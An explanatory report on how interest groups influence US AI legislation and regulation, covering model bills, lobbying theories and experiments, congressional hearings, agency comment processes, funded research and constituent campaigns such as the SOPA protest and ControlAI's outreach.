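An interest group that wants the same law in many states can write a model bill and offer it to legislators in each one. USA Today and The Arizona Republic, working with the Center for Public Integrity, compared known model bills with nearly one million bills from all 50 states and Congress in a two-year investigation published in 2019. They found that over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of those had become law.

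The reporters used an algorithm to find matching language. Such programs often cut each text into overlapping runs of words and count how many runs two texts share. With runs of ten words, a model bill of 1,000 words has 991 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters ten of them. A legislator could therefore scatter 20 single-word edits through the bill and still leave about 80% of the runs intact.

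A legislator who kept every idea but rewrote every sentence would leave almost no matching text. The investigation missed such bills, so its total undercounts borrowed ideas. Matching programs can also produce false alarms, because all statutes share stock phrases. A match doesn't show which text came first, so someone still has to trace the wording to its source. The Center for Public Integrity did this for dozens of bills and later offered a public tool that searches for a passage in other states' bills, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*.

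Legislators sometimes copied bills directly from interest groups. In 2017 the office of Robin Vos, speaker of Wisconsin's assembly, sent the legislature's lawyers a campus speech bill written by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked them to have it "drafted as stated". Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator who had sponsored 72 copied bills, told reporters that he had not known where they came from. His colleagues had sought his support with short memos that left out the bills' text and who had written it.

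Legislators with little experience copy model bills most often, according to the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez. They have a general outlook but don't know how to turn it into law. He argued that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network of legislators and companies, succeeds because it befriends new members as well as giving them bills. Progressive groups also write model bills but have invested less in those relationships.

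About a fifth of the copied bills became law. The investigation did not compare this with the rate for similar bills that legislators wrote themselves, so it can't show that model text helps a bill pass. Colorado twice rejected ALEC's "Asbestos Transparency Act", although 12 other states had adopted it. The bill required sick people to claim from compensation trusts before they could sue a company.

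Copied text in a bill doesn't prove hidden influence. Legislators have also used model bills to make it easier for members of the military to vote and to increase penalties for human trafficking. In AI policy, New York took its revenue threshold from California's published law. A text search would flag that overlap just as it would flag wording from a company's lawyer.

### Counting votes and changing the text late

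As a vote approaches, lobbyists sort members into supporters, opponents and those who might still change their minds. They ask the last group about their concerns and pass the answers to friendly legislators, who can discuss them with colleagues in private. This gives the bill's sponsor a more reliable count than a small staff could make alone. The count can still be wrong, because members sometimes give vague or conflicting answers and a party leader can change several votes overnight.

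The vote count also shows what a late amendment could achieve. If a bill is three votes short and all three missing members dislike the same clause, the sponsor has a strong reason to drop that clause. A company that lost the argument months earlier can then win a narrower version of what it wanted. Lobbyists like late changes because opponents have little time to read them, but a concession that wins three votes may lose four others. Both SB 53 and RAISE lost stricter provisions before they were finalised, though one can't tell from an edit alone whose request led to it.

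### Exchange, persuasion and subsidy

Political scientists disagree about why lobbying influences legislators. One explanation is that a group gives a legislator something useful, usually campaign money, in exchange for a vote or a favour. If so, groups would concentrate on members whose votes are for sale and could change the result, and legislators would mostly ignore groups with nothing to offer.

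Hall and Deardorff list several facts that do not fit the idea that groups trade contributions for votes. Political action committees, which collect donations and pass them to candidates, give mostly to legislators who already agree with them, and their median contribution was well under $1,000. One study of farm legislation implied that groups had bought votes in 1985 by adding just $180 to their contributions. Think tanks and research groups with no campaign money also get meetings. The trade would also be hard to enforce, because either side could take its benefit and then break the promise.

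Kalla and Broockman's results support a weaker version of exchange, in which donors get access but not necessarily votes. The emails did not say that the visitors had given to that member, so staff may have been thinking about future donations. Staff may also have assumed that donors cared or knew more about the bill.

A second theory is that lobbying works by persuasion. Lobbyists know things about a policy's effects or voters' opinions that could change a legislator's mind. If this is right, they should spend most of their time on undecided members. But lobbyists also have a reason to mislead legislators. Hearing from both sides helps, because each can expose the other's exaggerations.

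Bertrand and colleagues found signs that politicians are more willing to cross party lines for expertise than for ordinary contact. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. Bores did something similar when he sent his draft of RAISE to companies that might oppose it. However, specialists from the other party made up less than 8% of the lobbyists connected to an average politician, and studies of lobbying have repeatedly found that groups mostly talk to their allies.

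Hall and Deardorff build on this last fact to argue that lobbying is mainly a legislative subsidy, in which groups give free research, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share their goals. A legislator with two aides and twenty other priorities may care about AI safety but lack the time to work on it. A lobbyist can help by drafting the amendment and finding cosponsors, without needing to change the legislator's mind.

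A simplified version of their model shows why lobbyists choose strong allies. Suppose an office has 100 hours of its own and always spends a fixed share, *s*, of its total hours, including any donated ones, on AI. A group then donates *g* hours of finished work on AI. The office can move some of its own hours to other subjects, so total effort on AI rises by only *s* × *g*.

If an interest group donates 10 hours of work to an office that spends 20% of its time on AI, the office gains 2 hours for AI and 8 for its other priorities. An office that spends 60% of its time on AI gains 6 hours for it, so the group gets three times as much AI work by helping the stronger ally.

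The group can do better with what Hall and Deardorff call a matching grant, in which its help depends on the office's own effort. If the group adds half an hour for every hour the office spends on AI, and the first office keeps spending 20 hours, total effort on AI rises from 20 to 30 hours. The group has again given 10 hours, but this time the office hasn't moved any of its own hours to other work. In practice, the group works alongside an aide on an amendment instead of dropping off a report.

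The theory predicts that groups will help their strongest allies most, especially committee leaders and others who can get more done with the same help. It also predicts that groups will give undecided members very little help and opponents none. Lobbying should make allies work harder on a bill, which researchers will miss if they look only at votes. Research groups with no campaign money can have influence if they supply something useful.

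The subsidy theory can't explain why lobbyists rush to win over the last few members before a close vote. Hall and Deardorff accept this, and say persuasion or exchange makes sense when a member has weak views, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They think these three conditions seldom occur at the same time.

Their theory also gives a reason to object to lobbying even when no legislator sells a vote or betrays anyone. Groups with more money can give more help to legislators who already support their causes, so those causes get more of Congress's limited attention. In AI policy, a safety group and a large developer may both have sincere allies in Congress, while only the developer can offer those allies a team of lawyers.

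### Experiments in which lobbying had no effect

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures that tested whether lobbyists' information persuades legislators. The researchers worked with three real lobbyists and randomly chose which legislators would receive information about which bills. They found no evidence in any experiment that the information increased legislators' public support for the bills.

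In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed members of a southern state's lower house in person. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to discuss with them, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated an effect of −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. This estimate is compatible with anything from a decrease of about 5 points to an increase of about 3.

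A member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than outside advocates, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because two popular bills had, by chance, gone to the staff member unusually often. Adjusting for that reduced the effect to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be zero. An earlier experiment by Zelizer with the same staff member found a gain of about 5 points and is better evidence that such briefings can work.

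In the other three experiments, all in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to support the funding on Twitter. In two of them, the control group got the same request without the research page, so the comparison tested only the effect of the page. Support was 1.4% with the page and 2.9% without it in the first year, then 2.4% and 3.4% in the second. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, perhaps because the task had little appeal.

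These null results make it unlikely that giving a short briefing or emailing a fact sheet to a broad group of legislators late in the process persuades many of them to support a bill publicly. The results provide little evidence about lobbying over a bill's first draft or a clause in committee because, as Camp and colleagues note, the bills' contents were mostly settled before the experiments began.

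The northern experiments also left out some of the most powerful legislators. In the first, the lobbyist insisted on contacting certain party leaders, so the researchers could not assign those leaders at random. The last excluded party leaders and the heads of important committees. According to the subsidy theory, these are among the legislators with whom lobbying should achieve most. The null results are therefore evidence against broad persuasion, but they do not test Hall and Deardorff's main claim.

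Where lobbyists meet aides may also matter. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists gained support by taking legislative aides to dinner but not by meeting them in the capitol. The dinners raised public support by 12 percentage points. This suggests that the dinners in Austin may have been more than hospitality, although one experiment on a state education budget cannot show what they achieved.

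### Lobbying a president

Some decisions need no legislative majority, such as which advanced AI chips American companies may sell to China. The US administration controls those sales, so Nvidia could concentrate on the president. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Donald Trump and lobbied for months. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

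This kind of access does not depend on a large lobbying budget. Nvidia spent less than a fifth as much as Meta on federal lobbying in early 2026. Huang also did not need a committee hearing or a count of wavering members of Congress. But the order of events does not prove that he caused the decision, since nobody can observe what Trump would have done without him.

Permission to sell also proved less valuable than it first appeared. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

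A policy won through one relationship is vulnerable when that relationship comes under scrutiny.

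## Testimony, written comments and funded research

Testimony and written comments, unlike what Huang told Trump in private, leave a record that opponents, reporters and judges can read later. Interest groups prepare them with those readers in mind. Many groups also pay for the research that witnesses and commenters quote.

### How a committee builds a hearing

Witnesses can testify before a Senate committee only by invitation. Palmer (2007), in *Senate Committee Hearings*, calls the choice of witnesses one of the most important parts of planning a hearing. Staff choose witnesses in consultation with committee leaders, executive branch officials and leading figures on the issue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2009). A lobbyist can therefore suggest a chief executive or a sympathetic professor. On every committee except Appropriations, the minority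 party can call its own witnesses on at least one day, so the chair does not control the whole list. Staff also set the order of speakers, sometimes so that one witness can answer another, according to the service's 2015 guide to arranging witnesses.

Committees usually want a written statement 24 to 72 hours before the hearing and seldom limit its length, according to the Congressional Research Service. The spoken version is a brief summary. A company can put technical detail and even proposed wording for a bill in the written statement, then make its one or two main points on camera. Senators then ask questions, some of which lobbyists have suggested to them.

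After a hearing, staff can send witnesses more questions, as *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010) describes. Witnesses answer these "questions for the record" in writing, which gives their lawyers time to remove anything careless. But a senator can use the questions to ask for a plain yes or no on a particular clause, and a company will find it hard to disown a written answer.

### What testimony can achieve

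In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. His support made licensing sound less radical because he led the best-known AI company. That September, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework that included a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

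Two years after his first appearance, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Critics could compare this statement with his earlier testimony, although that testimony did not bind OpenAI.

A hearing does not advance a bill by itself, and it is hard to tell whether a witness has persuaded anyone. Senators often invite witnesses who already agree with them, so a senator who later repeats a witness's argument may have believed it before the hearing.

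In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the industry's influence on senators at six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings run to 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme, looking for ideas about AI that industry witnesses and senators shared.

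She found three claims: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies' success in AI protects American values. Her best evidence concerns the first claim. At the opening hearing, Altman said he hoped future tools would help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that current systems could not do it.

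Blumenthal also said at the second hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development. Two of that day's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for one. Leach argues that belief in AI's inevitability made senators dismiss such options too early.

The order of the hearings weakens Leach's claim that senators took these ideas from industry. She quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. She also quotes at length a warning about China's approach from an executive who appeared at the fifth hearing, but Senator Chris Coons had already contrasted Chinese and democratic values at the first. The senators may have heard these ideas earlier from lobbyists, or from many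 other sources.

Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she lists only eight of the 21 witnesses as solely from that industry. Three of those eight ran smaller firms and testified about election deepfakes. Another three witnesses combined industry with academic or ethics work. Elsewhere she counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, which does not match her list.

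Leach did all the coding herself and reports no check by a second reader, who might have found other themes. She gives examples of each theme but does not count how often people raised or challenged it. Her paper is good evidence that executives and several senators talked about AI in similar terms, but weak evidence about who influenced whom.

### How notice and comment works

Anyone can comment on a federal agency's proposed rules without an invitation. Before drafting a rule, an agency often publishes a request for information, which asks broad questions. The Supreme Court has held that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". The legal scholar Levin traces the history of this duty in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*.

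Because of this duty, commenters also write for the judge in a possible later lawsuit. Suppose an agency proposed a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents, and a developer sent in data showing that most of its alerts turned out to be false after five days. If the agency ignored the data, the developer could ask a court to strike down the deadline. Holm and Goodwin (2025) found that organised interests tended to file massive comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" in this way. Individuals mostly joined mass campaigns, whose near-identical letters gave the agency little new information.

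The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and interest groups can lobby during the review. Rules that drew more lobbying at this stage tended to have more changes made to their text, according to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020). Rules tended to change significantly when only business groups lobbied. The researchers did not find similarly strong effects when only public interest groups lobbied, but they had only a handful of such cases.

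An agency with good cause, such as an emergency, can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and allows public comments only afterwards (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). In *Access Denied* (2025), Minovi and Choiniere counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration, and found that the agencies had skipped the comment period for 182 of them. Some of those exceptions may have been lawful and routine, but a group that relies on comments alone could still miss its chance to influence a rule before it takes effect.

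### Who supplies evidence on AI

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence that commenters give federal agencies about AI. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files in which agencies collect responses to a proposal or a request for information. They dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, most of them written by individuals. After removing duplicates, campaign letters and unreadable files, they had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract the citations and help classify them, and checked samples by hand.

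A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The table shows how many sources other commenters cited for each source businesses cited, after adjusting for comment length. The figures marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
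| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited far more law, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to the associations they fund.

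Of 779 commenters, 56% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them produced more than half of all the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

Tran and colleagues tested the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else. Business comments contained less evidence than those of any other kind of organisation, so the researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone allow capture. They add that industry has large advantages in other areas, including lobbying, the media and testimony.

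However, citations are a poor measure of the information a company gives a regulator. A developer can describe its own test results or compliance costs without citing anything, and it may be the only source of that information. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Their study also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its data.

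The "honest brokers" of the title are experts who widen the range of policies under discussion, while "issue advocates" narrow it. Tran and colleagues put civil society groups in the first category because those groups cite many kinds of source. But the study did not record what any comment asked for, and an advocacy group can find many varied sources that all support the policy it favours.

### Whether comments change rules

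The study of AI comments could not measure their effect, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Research on other subjects gives a better idea of how much comments matter. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew as business made up a larger share of the commenters.

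In *Hearing, not heeding*, Love (2026) studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, tracking changes to their binding text separately from the explanation that agencies publish with it. When agencies cited a comment, they made no responsive change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They were especially likely to cite well-resourced groups and then reject those groups' requests. Love argues that agencies cite such comments to protect the rule in court while keeping control of its content.

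Both findings can be true, because companies could lose most of the arguments that an agency answers and still win more often than anyone else. Love's result is a reason not to treat a mention in the final rule as proof of influence, though lobbyists may be tempted to do so when they report to clients. A company that shaped the proposal before publication may also want no further changes.

Agencies grant small requests more often than large ones. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that, on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a company could present a substantive rewording of the 72-hour reporting deadline as a clarification.

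Only about a third of the obligations in proposed rules survive to the final version, according to Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. A change that matches someone's comment may have come from White House reviewers, private meetings or the agency's own reconsideration rather than from the comment.

The quality of a comment may matter more than the rank of its author. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, treated comments from members of Congress between 2010 and 2022. The commission responded more to better comments, but was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members. This is encouraging for small AI safety groups with good technical staff, if other agencies behave the same way.

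### Paying for research

An aide is more likely to trust a university paper than a company's own claims, which gives companies and advocacy groups a reason to fund research. Funding can shift the balance of published work without changing any researcher's views. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers favour licensing powerful models and everyone writes one paper a year. If a donor pays for those 20 to write three papers each, they will produce 60 of the year's 140 papers, raising the share written by supporters of licensing from 20% to 43%.

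Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how AI companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tank employees and others. The interviewees most often named these channels:

- Agenda-setting (15 interviews): steering lawmakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others
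- Advocacy (13): private meetings, dinners and briefings
- Academic capture (10): shaping research through money, jobs and access to computing power
- Information management (9): withholding facts about models, or publicising only the flattering ones
- Status (7): using technical prestige or fame to win deference
- Media capture (7): influencing coverage through sponsored articles, events and personal ties

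Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important at the time, although one of the others expected them to become so.

These numbers measure which channels the experts noticed, not which ones worked. The experts could have named a conspicuous channel that had little effect, or missed a private request that succeeded. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers, and nobody compared the answers with the text of bills. The experts were not a random sample, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of them thought that industry had not captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. The interviews took place before California and New York passed their frontier laws.

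The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises a study that identified 27 patterns of corporate influence in news articles about major AI events. The study has a similar weakness, because it could find only what journalists had reported.

Wei and colleagues describe how company support affects academic work. Universities often cannot afford the computing power needed to study large models, so researchers depend on companies for it and may choose questions that interest those companies. Companies can also fund professorships or put like-minded academics on advisory boards. One former congressional staffer said companies tend to support people who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view".

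Several interviewees saw the same risks in think tanks, which turn research into short papers that aides can use quickly. But lawmakers already prefer evidence that suits their side. Tran and colleagues cite work on congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties, which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by either side were cited by both. Funding may therefore do more to supply allies with evidence than to change opponents' minds, as the subsidy theory of lobbying would predict.

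### Paying for staff, and the money behind safety groups

Outside funders can also pay for experts to work in government. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI policy fellows in Senate offices, through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. One concern is that an aide may go easy on a sponsor. Another, which the former staffer raised with Wei and colleagues, is that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation.

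That effect is not necessarily bad, since an aide who understands models may stop a senator from proposing something unworkable. Another interviewee pointed out that government has no money for some of these jobs, so without sponsors they might go unfilled. Companies also have a legitimate interest in competent rules, because badly designed ones are expensive to follow.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Helen Toner from the center testified at the last of the six Senate hearings. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies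 and think tanks. The Future of Life Institute relies on a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency that it sold for about $665 million.

Critics quoted by *Politico* in 2023 said that Open Philanthropy's network was drawing Washington's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that licensing, which some Open Philanthropy grantees supported, would protect leading developers from competition. The funder had ties to two of those developers. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

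Defenders reply that fellows answer to the offices they join, not to Horizon or its donors, and that someone has to pay for work on risks to the public because the public will not organise to do it. Unlike most companies that fund research on a rule, most philanthropists do not stand to gain or lose money from it, so their conflict of interest is weaker, though ties to a developer can bring it back. This does not answer the complaint about attention, because if one donor pays for much of a field, the donor's view of which risks matter will affect who gets hired and what they study, even if every grantee is sincere.

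Wei and colleagues' own study shows how hard it is to find researchers without such ties. Its lead author was a fellow at the research organisation RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. The paper discloses this on its last page before the references, but it would not appear in lobbying reports, because research grants and fellows' salaries do not count as lobbying contacts.

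## Constituent campaigns, real and manufactured

Lawmakers want to know what their own voters think of a bill, as well as what experts say it would do. Interest groups therefore organise constituents, the people who live in a lawmaker's district or state, to write, call and visit before a decision. Many campaigns use paid staff and prewritten text, which does not by itself make them fake. In astroturfing, a sponsor conceals its role so that the campaign looks like spontaneous public feeling. The worst astroturfing campaigns use the names of people who never agreed to take part.

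### How a campaign turns supporters into pressure

An organiser starts with the lawmakers who could still change the result, such as undecided committee members, and looks for supporters in their districts. Messages from elsewhere usually have little effect, because many congressional offices use contact details to screen out non-constituents, according to *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), a study of how offices learn what voters want.

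The organiser then chooses a request that the lawmaker can grant and the group can check. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a letter that people could sign by text message in September 2026, asks members of Congress to co-sponsor and vote for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A member who only promised to take AI safety seriously could do nothing and still claim to have kept it.

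Most people on a mailing list ignore such appeals, so groups work on the wording. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes a test by the political scientist Hahrie Han with 3,750 members of a health care reform group. Of the members who received a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge. The rate rose to 8.9% when the email mentioned the member's earlier contact with the group, and to 11% when it quoted the member's own words.

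Alarming messages can discourage people from acting. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed about 100,000 people about climate change. Readers who learned that it threatened their food or their health became more favourable to environmental policy, but they were 15% and 13% less likely, respectively, to sign a petition than readers of a plain message. AI safety groups often lead with the risk of human extinction, so they may face the same trade-off, though people may react differently to AI.

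Email takes the least effort. In a phone campaign, a firm can ring constituents, describe the bill and connect anyone who agrees to the lawmaker's office. Visits take the most effort, and organisers often bring a local ally such as an employer or a union branch. Congressional staff consider letters from employees of a large local business more representative of the district than letters from self-described constituents or members of a citizens' group, according to earlier research cited in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*. Companies take advantage of this by asking their employees, customers and suppliers to write.

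Torres (2026) published a one-page card to prepare volunteers for half-hour meetings with lawmakers about AI risk, using material from the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. It includes answers to common objections and a reminder to make a specific request.

Messages count most shortly before a vote, when staff commonly check what constituents think. After the vote, the group tells its supporters what the lawmaker did and keeps in touch with the office. 79% of the congressional staff surveyed for the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) said groups should do more to get to know the aide who handles their issue.

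### How offices count messages

Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, including requests for tours. That is about 2,900 a week for each member. Staff enter emails, letters and calls into a database and label them by topic and position. Before a vote, they can look up how many constituents have written or called on each side.

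Counting constituent messages for and against a bill can mislead. During the 2017 fight over repealing the Affordable Care Act, one chief of staff sorted messages into three groups: people who supported the repeal bill, people who wanted to keep the health law, and people who opposed the bill because it did not repeal enough. A count of mail about frontier AI could mislead in the same way, since a constituent may oppose a safety bill for being too weak.

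In the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys, 99% of congressional staff in 2004, 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015 said that meeting constituents face to face would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker. The foundation reported 92% for individualised emails. ModernAction's *Answer what matters*, which promotes a tool for writing to Congress, gives 56% for form letters.

A personal message takes effort, so it suggests that the writer cares enough to remember the issue at the next election. It can also contain local facts. Nine in ten staff wanted to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% often received such information. A form letter shows much less, and staff may doubt that the sender even knows about it. The Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* found that half of those surveyed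 believed identical messages were sent without constituents' knowledge or consent, and another quarter were unsure.

These answers probably overstate constituents' influence. Aides have an obvious reason to say that voters matter, and "some influence" can mean very little. A membership group for association executives and Broadnet, which sells telephone town halls, sponsored the 2017 report.

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* includes a better test, although it too relied on imagined mail. The researchers asked 101 senior staff to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200) and whether their wording was similar or different. Staff rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to mention the letters to the member. Going from 2 letters to 20 raised the rating by 0.92 points, but going from 20 to 200 added only 0.44, which could be due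 to chance. Similar wording lowered the rating by 0.49. Only about one in ten of the staff contacted took part.

When constituents say nothing, legislative offices often ask interest groups for their views. One legislative director described contacting people to warn them that a bill would affect them, "because we want to hear from somebody". Offices receive little mail about the technical parts of an AI bill, so organised groups can get a hearing on those parts without seeking one.

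### Experiments with real votes

Two experiments measured whether constituents' messages changed how legislators voted. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition had its supporters email just one group. Legislators in that group received only about three emails each but were about 20 percentage points more likely to support the policy, according to *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

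Bergan and Richard Cole ran the second experiment, *Call Your Legislator*, during a 2011 campaign for an anti-bullying law in Michigan. They assigned each of the state's 148 legislators a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm rang constituents, read them a short description of the bill and put those who agreed through to their legislator to ask for a yes vote. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) put the effect at 11–12 percentage points. Extra calls made no detectable difference, and neither did a legislator's party or how competitive the district was.

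A third experiment gave legislators information without asking them for anything. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote with local opinion. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, found signs that they had shared the results with colleagues in the other half. Sharing would have influenced votes in both groups and narrowed the gap between them. Coppock estimated the total effect at about twice the original figure.

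These results suggest some legislators don't know what their voters want. Congressional offices rarely poll constituents on specific issues. A poll showed 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, for example, but a statewide figure doesn't show how voters in one district feel.

These effects are large compared with those of lobbyists' briefings and fact sheets, for which Camp and colleagues found no detectable effect, but the two vote experiments covered one state bill each. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails meant one for every thousand residents. In a US House district, the same proportion would be about 760 emails, or a quarter of the messages received in a typical week. Scaled the same way, 22 calls in a Michigan state House district would become about 190. A well-organised group could manage either number in a few districts.

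The bigger obstacle is that members of Congress already know a lot about the most prominent bills, including where their party leaders stand and which donors care. Bergan expected a smaller effect on publicised and polarising issues. Neither experiment included an opposing campaign of equal strength. The results therefore apply best to a little-known AI bill in a state legislature or an obscure amendment in Congress, and least to a final vote on preemption that both parties are following.

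*Writing your representatives* tries to extend them anyway. Its model estimates that 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing the result of a vote in Congress. It puts the cost of getting a bill through California's legislature at about $3.1 million, but warns that nobody could just buy a law this way. The post appears to be wrong in listing 22 as the average number of calls in Michigan, since that was the lowest of the three target numbers of calls. If the groups were of equal size, the average was 40, which cuts the effect per call from about 0.55 points to 0.3. An effect per call may not mean much anyway, because 65 calls worked no better than 22.

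### The protest that stopped SOPA and PIPA

In January 2012, mass contact from constituents stopped two bills in Congress. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate targeted foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music. The bills would have let courts order search engines, payment companies and advertising networks to cut those sites off. Film studios and record labels backed the legislation, and each bill had sponsors from both parties.

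On 18 January, six days before a planned Senate vote, the English Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest page for 24 hours. More than 8 million American readers used the page to look up their representatives by postcode. Google put a black bar over its logo and collected 7 million signatures. ProPublica, a news organisation that tracked members' positions, counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents in Congress that day, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents by the next. On 20 January, the Senate's majority leader postponed the vote and the House sponsor shelved SOPA, and neither bill returned.

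The websites that organised the protest could reach much of the country for free, which no ordinary interest group can do. Readers could also see what a blocked website might look like. The request was simple, the vote was close, and members could switch sides without defying their party. Stopping a bill also takes less agreement than passing one, because opponents only need to delay it.

Wikipedia's editors and Google openly organised the campaign, so it was not astroturfing, even though Google had a commercial interest. Four days before the protest, the White House had criticised central parts of the bills, and sponsors were already retreating from a plan to block websites through the internet's address system. The protest probably killed bills that were already weakened, and how quickly members changed their positions is good evidence that it mattered.

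A company can mobilise a large audience and still lose. In March 2024, TikTok showed American users a notice urging them to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. The calls overwhelmed many offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. Members of both parties saw TikTok's Chinese ownership as a security risk, and the calls seemed to confirm their fear that the company could mobilise Americans at will.

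### AI campaigns in 2025 and 2026

AI safety groups have no comparable platform, so they build lists of supporters. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has published the most detailed counts. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says more than 30,000 people used the group's tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five messages per person. Even if every message had gone to Congress, each member would have received about five a week.

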